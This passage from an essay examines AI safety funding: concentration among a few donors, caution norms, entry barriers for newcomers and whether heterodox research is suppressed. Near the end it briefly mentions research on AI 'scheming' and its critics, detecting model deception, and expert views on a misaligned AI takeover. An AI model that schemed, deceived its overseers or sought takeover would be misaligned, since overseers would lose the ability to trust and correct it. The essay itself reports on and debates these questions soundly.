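Public criticism does put some pressure on funders, but making a donor more answerable to the public would not necessarily make it more adventurous or more open. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it was leaving several small areas, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said the public holds a donor responsible for whatever its money leads to, even if someone else chose the grant. He also said he gave few details because critics used them in further attacks.

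The last step in the argument is the weakest, because caution doesn't create the concentration of control. Even if everyone in AI safety stopped worrying about accidental harm, a founder who needed $1 million would still have to ask the people who had it. But caution can make the effects of that concentration worse.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason for extra caution only when others could also act, so a project's only possible funder has no reason to raise its bar. A cautious funder also does much more harm when it has no competitors. If a sole funder raises its bar by one standard deviation, which would be right for one of four independent funders, it will turn down half of all projects whose true value is +1. If four independent funders all used that bar, only 6% of such projects would go unfunded.

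Something like this may have happened at Open Philanthropy. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka says that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. After that, he says, projects had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. Moskovitz has objected to people reducing his reasons to public relations, and says his energy, attention and political influence were also limited. On either account, good projects could lose funding for reasons unrelated to their merits.

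The areas that Good Ventures stopped funding had accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving, and the losses fell on a few groups that had little other funding available. In October 2025, Good Ventures resumed funding in some of these areas, including digital minds, and became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy.

### Ngo's warning about power

Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) makes a broader version of the complaint. He argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. He doesn't mean that its members are selfish, or even that they are wrong to do this. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and giving preference for jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk.

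Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, thinks this tendency is stronger in AI safety than in most other advocacy groups. People in the field judge actions by their consequences, and power is useful for almost any goal. They also feel that time is short and that nobody else will act, and they have concentrated on recruiting similar people from elite backgrounds. But the wider world resists groups that seem to be gathering power, whatever their motives. He cites the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for open-source AI as examples.

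As remedies, he proposes doing work that outsiders regard as legitimate, such as informing the public, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He later added that people should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that things go well, because that belief tempts them to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

One commenter on the EA Forum replied that the community could simply get better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this was uncooperative. Another said that people who still dismiss AI risk probably lack some important kinds of competence. Ngo answered that people who take it seriously tend to lack other kinds, since those who are good with abstract ideas are often bad at acting quickly in messy situations. A later reviewer on LessWrong accepted Ngo's facts but now thought the post was of little use. The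 reviewer thought that American politics will polarise any issue that becomes prominent, so even cooperative campaigners must choose between getting attention and avoiding a partisan fight.

Ngo supports his claim about other advocacy groups with examples rather than a systematic comparison, and most such groups also raise money and seek influence. His argument is mainly about how the community treats the outside world, so it doesn't show that funders mistreat newcomers. It is still relevant to how coordination looks to outsiders. If a few donors pay for most of the field and newcomers are expected to consult established people before acting, an outsider may reasonably see an attempt at control, even if everyone involved only wants to avoid mistakes. The advice to stop trying to ensure good outcomes also applies to a grantmaker who thinks she must prevent every bad project.

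### What funders say in reply

Funders can answer that rejecting a grant application does not forbid the project, since the founder can still look for money elsewhere. The strength of this reply depends on how much other funding is available, and there is more now than in 2025. Some groups already draw on a wide range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI had five principal supporters in 2025, including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences.

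But FAR.AI was already established, and newcomers may find the advice to look elsewhere less helpful. In May 2026, after Coefficient declined his request for $1 million, the founder of the safety platform Coordinal Research wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". That description is fairly accurate for anyone who needs $1 million and has no contacts, although the founder is not a neutral judge and Coefficient may have been right about his project.

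Funders also point out that somebody has to judge quality. This is true, because money spent on a bad project isn't available for a good one, and some projects do harm. But that doesn't mean the same people should do nearly all the judging, since a second funder can correct the first one's mistakes. For example, Coefficient admits that it was slow to notice that better AI systems had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of this work.

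The funders' best reply is that the field is concentrated because few other people have offered to pay. Coefficient has publicly asked for more donors and advises the ones it finds. It says it can usually recommend grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' least promising AI safety grants. Coefficient says this to attract donors, but it is also admitting that Good Ventures leaves some very good projects unfunded. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors, across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. These donors give their grantees more sources of money, but they add little independent judgement about which projects to fund if they follow Coefficient's recommendations.

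The shortage of donors also has causes inside the community. For years, effective altruist groups advised people against taking well-paid jobs in order to donate, partly because Open Philanthropy and FTX seemed to have plenty of money. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' decision, a forum member regretted giving this advice before FTX collapsed and accused senior members of discouraging efforts to find more donors. So a widely shared opinion about what the field needed probably helped concentrate its funding, but that opinion was about careers and had little to do with fear of harmful projects.

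Coefficient says it is also short of grantmakers and good proposals. Muehlhauser writes that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in her first year, and that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually stays unspent in an account. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient appeal, says that most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications.

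A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo, that could each make good use of another $10 million. He also argued that SFF's part-time evaluators distribute millions after a month or two of work, and that Coefficient should be able to do the same unless the method doesn't work, in which case SFF should stop. Another commenter replied that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the last year. Muehlhauser said that SFF mainly responds to applications, whereas finding a gap and recruiting someone to fill it takes much longer. This explains why Coefficient needs more staff, but not why it has to do the slower kind of grantmaking itself, a choice that gives it more influence over which organisations exist.

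Coefficient's own chief executive recognises this danger. In his letter, he warns against funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### Advice to give independently

A 2026 post on LessWrong suggested a remedy that doesn't depend on the large funders. It addressed people who earn less than $200,000, give away a tenth of their income and know a lot about some narrow subject. Many of them donate to charities that GiveWell recommends. The post praised this but argued that they would do more good by relying on their own knowledge. It advised them to save the money until they find a project that they can justify without deferring to anyone and are unusually well placed to judge, which might happen once or twice a year. Large funders spread their money over many causes and approaches, and the post argued that small donors would achieve the same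 spread as a group if they all specialised.

It suggested looking for research that a general grantmaker would struggle to assess, projects that need a little money before an institution will consider them, and projects that the large funders can't support or would be harmed by supporting. It named the unilateralist's curse as the first risk and recommended projects with limited downsides.

Requiring specialist knowledge also helps, because it reduces the number of people who might fund a given project. In the earlier model, at least one person pays for a harmful project 82% of the time when ten people can, and 29% of the time when two can. But the post's first example of a suitable cause is political donations, which don't always have limited downsides. A project that would embarrass a large funder is also more likely than most to have been considered and rejected by others. Before paying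 for either kind of project, a donor should find out who has already declined to fund it and why.

A donor who replied to the post described a case where independence clearly helped. A Canadian group that briefs members of parliament about AI urgently needed money but feared that foreign donations would damage its credibility. The group wasn't a registered charity, and the donor had already put that year's giving into an account that could pay only registered charities. The donor found the money anyway, paid for a few more months of the group's work, and now advises against locking up a whole year's donations.

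Someone who earns $200,000 a year and donates a tenth of it gives $20,000, so it would take 50,000 such donors to match what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. These donors can't do much to change each funder's share of the total, but $20,000 is nearly three times BlueDot's average grant. One donor who understands a small project may therefore be able to fund it after a large funder has refused.

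## Does caution slow new entrants more than it prevents harm?

A founder who already knows people in the field can follow the usual advice about caution in an afternoon, by messaging a few friends and adjusting her plan. Someone without contacts has to find out who the experienced people are, write to strangers and wait. Critics of the norm say that review, waiting and general discouragement therefore fall hardest on newcomers, and that the resulting losses go unseen. Few people will hear of a good project that its founder gave up while waiting for replies, whereas they may discuss a harmful one for years.

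### Hobbhahn's argument for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) made the best-known case for letting more people start organisations. Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research and warned readers that this made him biased. He accepted that most people should normally join an existing organisation, but he thought AI safety was turning away far too many capable people for that to be good advice.

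He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many good enough people as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method. He based the estimate on reading applications to Apollo, talking to others who were hiring, and seeing whom the training programmes and AI companies rejected.

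Hobbhahn also argued that failed organisations would do little harm. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, he argued, most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. They could also take their experience to another group. He suggested that funders offer a starter package of perhaps $250,000 to $500,000, enough for five people to work together for six months and then disband if it wasn't going well. His argument leaves room for caution, since this package is a staged pilot.

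He agreed that some organisations could do harm by speeding up AI, but pointed out that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the frontier. He also advised founders to consult trusted outsiders about what to publish. The point about money is a good one for research groups but much weaker for outreach, since a clumsy briefing to a minister costs almost nothing.

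The comments show how caution and a shortage of staff reinforced each other. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, wrote that she had deliberately not invited open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than to retrain or do a PhD, because new organisations, especially those with young founders, had often led to complications. Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, thought that most other institutional funders in this area saved their money, followed Open Philanthropy or chose projects that were "obviously safe". Few of them would have been receptive to a newcomer with an unusual plan.

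Another commenter, Ben West, thought that most people able to found an organisation would do more good as managers in an existing one. Hobbhahn agreed that this was true of many, probably most. But someone else pointed out that many people live in countries with no AI safety organisations and can't or don't want to move.

### What has changed since 2023

The number of organisations has grown. In the lists that accompany *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, 30 of the 70 technical entries and 20 of the 45 non-technical ones date from 2023 or later. Some are government bodies or university groups, and a list drawn up in 2025 probably misses small organisations that had already failed. Still, founders were clearly able to start new organisations after Hobbhahn's post.

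The field grew much more slowly than he wanted. He thought it should grow tenfold every two years, and that existing organisations could manage tenfold every four years by themselves. It grew an estimated 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate tenfold growth takes almost seven years. He based his target on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which employed hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody knows whether alignment needs anything like that many. But he seems to have been right that existing organisations would not expand fast enough by themselves.

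Founders now have more support than before. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) lists several incubators, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures, though Kidd, who helped build MATS, thinks these programmes came late. MATS has since added a track for founders, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, used to be wary of new organisations but now advertises for people to start them. Kidd also accuses funders of having held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, and says that an influential 2022 memo warned against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field. He concedes that slowing an organisation down can be right in particular cases, and he describes his post as "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like.

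The number of applicants has grown faster than the number of places. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, says that MATS had 461 applicants and 60 fellows in summer 2023. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers. If the earlier figures are right, applications nearly quintupled in three years while places roughly doubled. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a move to three cohorts a year, which will help, though some people rejected from one cohort will presumably apply to the next.

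### What it takes to get in

The grant figures look more favorable to applicants than the training figures. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) gives the number of applications and grants for two periods when she worked at the fund.

| Where people applied | Applications | Accepted | Applications per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | 211 | 34 (16%) | 6 |
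| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 (30%) | 3 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 (5.7%) | 17 |

The fund was accepting a larger share of applications just as its workload quadrupled. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of its applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited much longer. Most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week, alongside a main job. FTX's collapse then brought more applications and made each decision harder. Bergal apologised to applicants and accepted a fair share of the blame. The delays happened because the fund had too few people to read applications, and none came from careful thought about whether projects might do harm.

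Applying elsewhere might not have been quicker. At the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2023 Q&A, one of its managers predicted that most of the fund's grantees, if they applied to Open Philanthropy, would either wait many months or quickly hear that it had no time to evaluate them. In early 2025 the fund went back to fixed rounds, partly to make replies more predictable, and promised answers within 44 days of the deadline and most of the money within 74. An organisation with savings can wait that long, but someone who has to give notice at work or renew a lease may not be able to.

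Applying takes a lot of work too. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on the MATS application alone: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. Yeedrag didn't receive an offer. In the summer 2026 round, 393 people were invited to at least a work test or interview but received no offer. If they each spent as long as yeedrag, they spent more than 8,600 hours in total, or nearly five years of full-time work. Some of that work wasn't wasted, since yeedrag reused the polished answers for other programmes.

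These barriers would be easier to defend if selection reliably picked the best people. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings mentors later gave fellows. In three cohorts, the information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with how well they did afterwards. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, so it is unknown how the others would have done, and a test that barely distinguishes among the strongest applicants may still help screen out the weakest. But many applicants who narrowly missed a place were probably as good as some who got one.

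Contacts help as well. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type. They were only modestly associated with mentors' later ratings, mostly because applicants who had them were also strong in other ways. The analysis nevertheless recommends flagging these references to the people who make the final choice. That may save reviewers time, but it will also favour applicants who already have contacts in the field.

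The same is true of money and office space. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, replying to Bergal, said she had become sceptical of an arrangement that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Kidd writes that without a workshop held in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have found it hard to make the connections that helped MATS grow. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that most people in the field work in five cities: San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) notes that some people can't take up a fellowship because of visas, location or timing, none of which reflects their ability. It recommends tailoring rejection letters so that promising applicants know what to try next, which would reduce discouragement without adding places.

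So entry is hard, and it's harder for people without contacts. But most of the numbers measure how few places, reviewers and mentors there are. Acceptance rates could be much the same in a field where nobody had heard of the unilateralist's curse. The clearest evidence that caution itself raised the standard for entry is Cotra's statement about new organisations, though she also gave lack of staff as a reason.

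### The projects nobody counts

The critics' central claim is about projects that never happened, and there is almost no evidence about these. Nobody seems to have surveyed would-be founders about projects they dropped after hearing warnings about harm, or tracked what rejected applicants did next. MATS surveys its alumni, but they were all accepted, and MATS warns that those who respond tend to be the more successful ones. The norm is that organisers consult peers informally, but there are no published figures for how long they wait when they do.

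A few cases are on record, but they only partly fit the complaint. Colbourn spent sixteen months on his fellowship for eminent scientists, but he also lacked a host. Lightspeed Grants was delayed about three years, mainly because its developer couldn't get funding. A staff member guessed that funders had turned Arkose down because they feared it would annoy senior researchers. Only the project that an organiser described on the Effective Altruism Forum clearly stopped because advisers feared harm, and nobody can say whether it would have been any good.

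Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Any who never got a place must have been close in quality to the weakest of those who did, so asking both groups in two years what they had done would give a fair idea of how much a rejection holds people back. Funders could do the same with the applications they found hardest to decide on.

### A test with a hundred proposals

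Until somebody collects such data, a worked example can show what the argument depends on. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposals are good and worth +2 each, and the other ten each do harm of size H. Review stops 60% of the harmful proposals, but it also blocks 20% of the good ones and delays the remaining good ones, which reduces their value by 10%.

| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that go ahead | 90 | 72 |
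| Value of each | 2 | 1.8 |
| Harmful projects that go ahead | 10 | 4 |
| Total value if H = 5 | +130 | +109.6 |
| Total value if H = 20 | −20 | +49.6 |

If each harmful project does H units of harm, the net benefit is 180 − 10H without review and 129.6 − 4H with it. Review reduces benefits by 50.4 and prevents 6H of harm, so it is worthwhile only if H exceeds 8.4, a little over four times the value of a good project. At H = 5, two and a half times the value of a good project, the field would do better to let every project go ahead.

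Good projects that reviewers wrongly block account for 36 of the 50.4 lost, and delay accounts for the other 14.4. In this example, better judgement would help more than quicker answers would.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a good deal:

| Change to the example | Review pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.4 |
| Review blocks 10% of good projects, not 20% | 5.7 |
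| Delay costs the surviving projects nothing | 6.0 |
| Delay costs them 30% of their value | 13.2 |
| Review stops 30% of harmful projects, not 60% | 16.8 |
| Only 5 of the 100 proposals are harmful | 17.7 |

None of the inputs needed to weigh delay against prevented harm is known. Waiting times are the best documented, but the value lost by waiting depends on the project. Nobody has measured how often reviewers block good outreach or recognise harmful outreach, and the potential harm may be a hundred times larger for one project than for another.

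Of these inputs, only the share of harmful projects has even a rough estimate. Kidd could name two start-ups from the AI safety community, both selling training environments for AI systems, that he thought worked against its aims, compared with about 150 organisations that supported them. He was sure there were other harmful ones. With 2 harmful projects for every 150 good ones and the other inputs unchanged, review is worthwhile only if H exceeds 70, which is 35 times the value of a good project.

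But a critic in the comments named the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind as the obvious examples of AI safety founders. If all three companies count as harmful, which is disputed, there are 5 harmful projects and the threshold falls to 28. Their harm could also far exceed that threshold, since the critic considers the industry's machine-learning jobs "centrally responsible" for the risk from AI. Both counts also omit proposals that never started, some of which reviewers may have been right to stop.

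Including the AI companies also raises questions about the reviewers' judgment. Hobbhahn points out that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy. The field's main funder thus reviewed and supported what became the field's most contested project. If reviewers reject small blunders but approve the largest ones, they may stop 60% of harmful projects but prevent much less than 60% of the harm.

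### What weak projects cost everyone else

Defenders of review would say the example is too generous in treating a failed project as harmless to others, because even a weak project needs a mentor, a manager and the attention of busy people. Hobbhahn had heard this objection and answered that mentors have to start somewhere. He thought many fairly junior people could already mentor others, and that a good number of experienced people worked at large companies where they had little reason to. Some evidence supports him. Kidd reports that MATS accepted everybody who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Many people are evidently willing to mentor, though it is unclear whether the other 73% would have been good at it.

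Kidd's critic had a different worry about numbers, that a field can't simply invite everyone and then filter out the weak ones. He thought people who have built their identity around belonging will resent rejection and learn to look good to the selectors, making everyone harder to judge, including good newcomers. He also said the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse, and that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd called this last claim incorrect and replied that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen.

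The later analysis by MATS doesn't support either of them very well. Over four cohorts, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share they rated highly stayed at about 25% to 35%. The critic can still argue that mentors now care more about machine-learning skill and less about understanding the problem, which Kidd largely accepts. But if growth had badly diluted the programme by the mentors' own standards, their ratings should have fallen.

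Defenders of caution also argue that announcing a project may put off somebody better placed to do it. This doesn't seem to happen much in research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists seven interpretability groups founded in 2023 and 2024, so the first can't have deterred everyone else. Deterrence is more plausible where there is room for only one project, such as a national training course for civil servants or a fellowship for Nobel laureates. Even there, caution can do the same damage. The news that someone better placed would contact Terence Tao gave everyone else a reason to drop the idea.

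As 80,000 Hours feared, cautious people may also over-apply the advice while reckless ones ignore it. Kidd thinks people who worry about AI catastrophe already tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, nearly the opposite of what starting an organisation requires. An effective altruist who had himself warned about harmful projects said the warning had at some point shrunk to the slogan "do not start projects, they fail and it is dangerous", and that some good work was lost as a result. Another community builder said that when colleagues came to doubt that their recruiting did good, they left and more enthusiastic people replaced them. A general warning could make such a group less careful by driving out the people who took it seriously.

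In the worked example, if harmful founders are half as likely as expected to heed a warning, the warning stops 30% of their projects and the break-even point doubles to 16.8. The break-even point rises further if good founders are also easier to scare than expected. A funder's refusal is harder to ignore than a warning, at least for anyone who needs the money. So reviewing particular applications is likely to do more good than repeating the general advice, which mostly reaches people who were already worried.

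### When there is little time left

How much a delay reduces a project's value depends on how soon AI becomes transformative. In 2023 Hobbhahn cited Cotra's median estimate of about 2040 but thought 2033 or earlier more likely. If a project does good at a steady rate from its start until AI advances so far that the project no longer matters, the share of its value lost to a delay is the length of the delay divided by the time left.

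| Time left | 74-day wait for a grant | Sixteen months of consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years (about 2040) | 1% | 10% |
| 7 years (about 2033) | 3% | 19% |
| 2 years | 10% | 67% |

Someone who expects fourteen more years can see a slow grant as a nuisance. With two years left, the same wait is as great a loss as the delay in the worked example, and a wait as long as Colbourn's would raise the break-even point from 8.4 to 22.

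The steady rate is a simplification. A reading group for first-year students may do nothing useful for five years and then produce several researchers. If only two years remain to influence how AI develops, the group would achieve little even if it started today, so little is lost by blocking it. Caution does the most harm when it delays projects that could help soon but take time to set up, such as preparing officials for a law that parliament will debate next year.

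Mistakes can also do more harm when timelines are short. Suppose a campaigner offends a minister, and the effect of the bad impression halves every two years as people forget or change jobs. Only about 3% of the effect will remain if the important decision is ten years away, but half will remain if it is two years away. A shorter timeline also leaves less time to find another minister or to notice that the campaign isn't working. In the worked example, this means a larger H, which strengthens the case for review.

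Whether caution slows new entrants more than it prevents harm depends on the project. A new research group that wastes six months has probably done little lasting harm, so if AI timelines are short, it makes sense to fund more such groups quickly, as Hobbhahn wanted. A group that wants to be the first to lobby a government may not get a second chance, so the case for caution is stronger.

Neither effect is a reason for slow review. If two years remain, spending a week asking people reduces a project's value by about 1%, and such a short delay lowers the break-even point in the example to 6.2. An organiser can keep the wait that short by setting a deadline, as P. did for the email to Tao.

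## Are heterodox approaches suppressed or only unsuccessful?

Funders also turn down people with contacts, savings and time to wait because they don't believe in those people's plans. A *heterodox approach* is a research direction or strategy that departs from what the field's main funders and organisations favour at the time. Public campaigning was one for years. What counts as heterodox changes. In 2013 the mathematics of ideal rational agents was close to the centre of AI safety, and hardly anybody tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Today such testing is close to the centre, and relatively few people work on the mathematics.

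Critics say the field shuts out heterodox approaches, and defenders say that most heterodox ideas are bad. An approach can be missing for at least three reasons, each of which predicts different evidence. Competent people may have judged it and found it weak. Reviewers may have rejected it without the expertise or time to judge it. The people who believed in it may have kept quiet for fear of offending a funder.

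| Why the approach is missing | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Competent reviewers found it weak | Specific objections in writing; independent funders who reach the same verdict; later results that bear them out |
| Reviewers couldn't judge it | Rejections without reasons, or with reasons that specialists recognise as mistakes; acceptance by funders who know the subject |
| Its supporters kept quiet | Few applications or drafts; opinions that people share in private but won't sign; more open dissent from people with secure jobs |

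The quality of the typical rejected proposal is weak evidence of how many good proposals reviewers miss. Suppose funders receive 100 heterodox proposals, of which 20 are good. Expert reviewers who are right 80% of the time accept 16 good proposals and 16 weak ones, so they miss four good ones. Reviewers who don't understand the subject, and accept one proposal in twenty more or less at random, accept one good proposal and four weak ones, so they miss 19. Yet weak proposals make up most of the rejections in both cases, 94% for the experts and 80% for the others.

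So a defender who reads a few rejected proposals and finds most of them weak has learned little about the reviewers. Rejected applicants are no better guide, because they tend to blame the reviewer, and in this example at least four in five would be wrong about the merits of their own proposal. A proper test would give outside specialists a sample of proposals, without telling them which were funded, and count the good ones that the funders had rejected. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a test, so the evidence comes from individual cases, interviews and the history of the field's ideas.

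### The paper that senior scholars wanted to stop

The best-known complaint about fear concerns the study of existential risk, a broader field that overlaps with AI safety and shares some of its funders. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying such risks were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. They focused on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the field's oldest and most influential. They wanted the field to include a wider range of disciplines and values, and decisions about catastrophic risks to be more democratic.

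In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how the paper came to be published. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to be sceptical. The published version was the 28th. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the argument, but others accused the authors of poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication. According to Cremer, those who tried to prevent it were often senior scholars who mainly feared that the paper would offend funders. They told the authors privately that people who criticised central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Other people thanked them privately but didn't want to be named.

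Fear would explain this gap between what people said in private and in public. But Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified, and several funders quickly replied that it wasn't. One said the paper wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to fund detailed criticism of its ideas, and the head of EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, said the organization was interested in doing the same.

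Cremer accepted much of this. She said in the discussion that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite of what the senior scholars feared, and that she had asked those scholars for evidence and found it unconvincing. She worried more about people lower down, who influence junior researchers' jobs and money and act on what they imagine the main funder wants.

Such people may be acting sensibly. Suppose a researcher values publishing a critical paper as much as a month's salary, and losing her funding would cost her two years' salary. A 5% chance of losing it is enough to put her off. If an institute's director would lose the funding for twenty such researchers, and cares about all their salaries, a one in 400 chance is enough. This may be why the warnings came from senior people. It also means a funder's public promise will reassure them only if they believe it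 almost completely. Funders do sometimes act on what people say in public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did so with John Wentworth, and although that was a different funder, nearly five years later, it makes the fear easier to understand.

Some readers simply thought the paper was bad. One commenter wrote that it covered too much, asserted things it should have argued for, and ignored obvious replies. For example, the commenter said it dismissed the case for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and didn't discuss how a democracy would represent future generations. Another objected that it presented Nick Bostrom's speculation about mass surveillance as a recommendation. A third later pointed out that Emile Torres, an outspoken opponent of the community's ideas, had originally been a co-author, which could explain why some reviewers found the paper hostile. Cremer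 answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, not settle them. She also thought reviewers had demanded far more evidence from it than from orthodox ideas.

The paper may well have had these faults, but they don't justify stopping it for fear of a funder. The senior scholars remain anonymous and haven't given their side. On the available evidence, some people were probably afraid and acted on it, but nobody has shown that a funder punished the authors, or knows how many other papers fear has stopped. Another group of critics, later asked for examples, replied that there would naturally be few because people hadn't published them. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test without something like an anonymous survey.

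### A judgement that nobody published

A case from the same discussion helps distinguish a poor idea from one that nobody examined. The case is from global health, but one of the funders was Open Philanthropy. Michael Plant, a philosopher who studies happiness, wanted charity evaluators to measure how much a programme improves people's own reports of their wellbeing. He said he had raised this with GiveWell about once a year from 2015. In his account, the staff didn't seem to know the research and gave vague objections that changed each time. Other people then asked him what GiveWell thought, and took its lack of interest as a reason not to look into the idea.

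An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that he had investigated the subject in 2015 and found poorly validated measures, unconvincing trials and one whole literature that had used the wrong statistical test for decades. He had read some of Plant's work since then and disagreed with it. But Open Philanthropy had published only notes from a few conversations, not its conclusions. Plant said it would have helped to hear the objections at the time. He also thought some of them applied to particular treatments, such as keeping a gratitude journal, and not to measuring wellbeing in general.

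So one funder had judged the idea weak, while another, if Plant is right, had barely looked at it. He couldn't tell the two cases apart because neither funder had explained its reasons. GiveWell began to engage seriously in 2021, after Plant's institute had shown how wellbeing data could change GiveWell's estimates and, as he understood it, some donors had asked for GiveWell's opinion. A published explanation in 2015 would have let him answer the objections or drop the idea six years earlier.

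### What seventeen experts said

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, eight said it was too insular, and four said its members didn't think independently enough. McLean doesn't say how many people said both, so between eight and twelve made at least one of these complaints.

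They meant different things by insularity. Two of the eight thought the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers, two wanted more contact with universities, and two disliked its jargon. Another two said that its computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists, who see values as something people produce by interacting, not as a fixed list. A proposal based on her view could easily reach a reviewer who was unfamiliar with the idea.

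Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work with others who thought like them. Ole Jorgensen had a milder explanation, that many people defer to others without realising it. If he is right, an approach can also be missing because nobody in the field has thought of it, without any reviewer having rejected it or anyone being afraid to propose it.

The question was open-ended, so others among the 17 might have agreed if McLean had asked them directly about insularity. But the sample can't show how common the complaint is in the field. McLean chose people partly for their seniority, their varied opinions and how easy they were to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded, was available.

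The same interviews, which revealed more disagreement than McLean had expected, count against the idea that the field enforces a single view. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two rejected it. Evan Hubinger thought that detecting deception required mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy thought the field should shift some effort towards testing how models behave.

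People can evidently hold unpopular opinions about AI and still have senior jobs in the field. But these people were already insiders, so their disagreements are weaker evidence about how the field treats a newcomer with a heterodox approach and no reputation.

### Who checks the research

The main complaint in Transformer's December 2025 essay on insularity is the lack of outside review. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong or as preprints, where readers may respond within hours but no independent specialist has to review the work. The more selective AI Alignment Forum admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning journals and conferences. Some told him they already worked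 with everyone they wanted to talk to, or didn't know how to write that sort of paper.

This makes it easier for the field to overlook what neighbouring fields know. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. In 2025 other researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers, and compared the work to 1970s research on ape language, in which enthusiasts read too much into what they saw. Reviewers who don't know the neighbouring research may also reject good proposals from those fields.

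Academic peer review has its own faults. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for work on the newest models. Some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to write their reviews. AI safety was also a heterodox approach itself until recently. Most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so its supporters found their own donors and built their own forums. People in AI safety therefore have good reason to know that an idea can be ignored without having been refuted, though this doesn't show that today's outsiders are right.

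Employers can discourage research in the same way that Cremer and Kemp said funders do. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything that might look bad. Researchers who expected trouble getting permission to publish were less willing to start a project.

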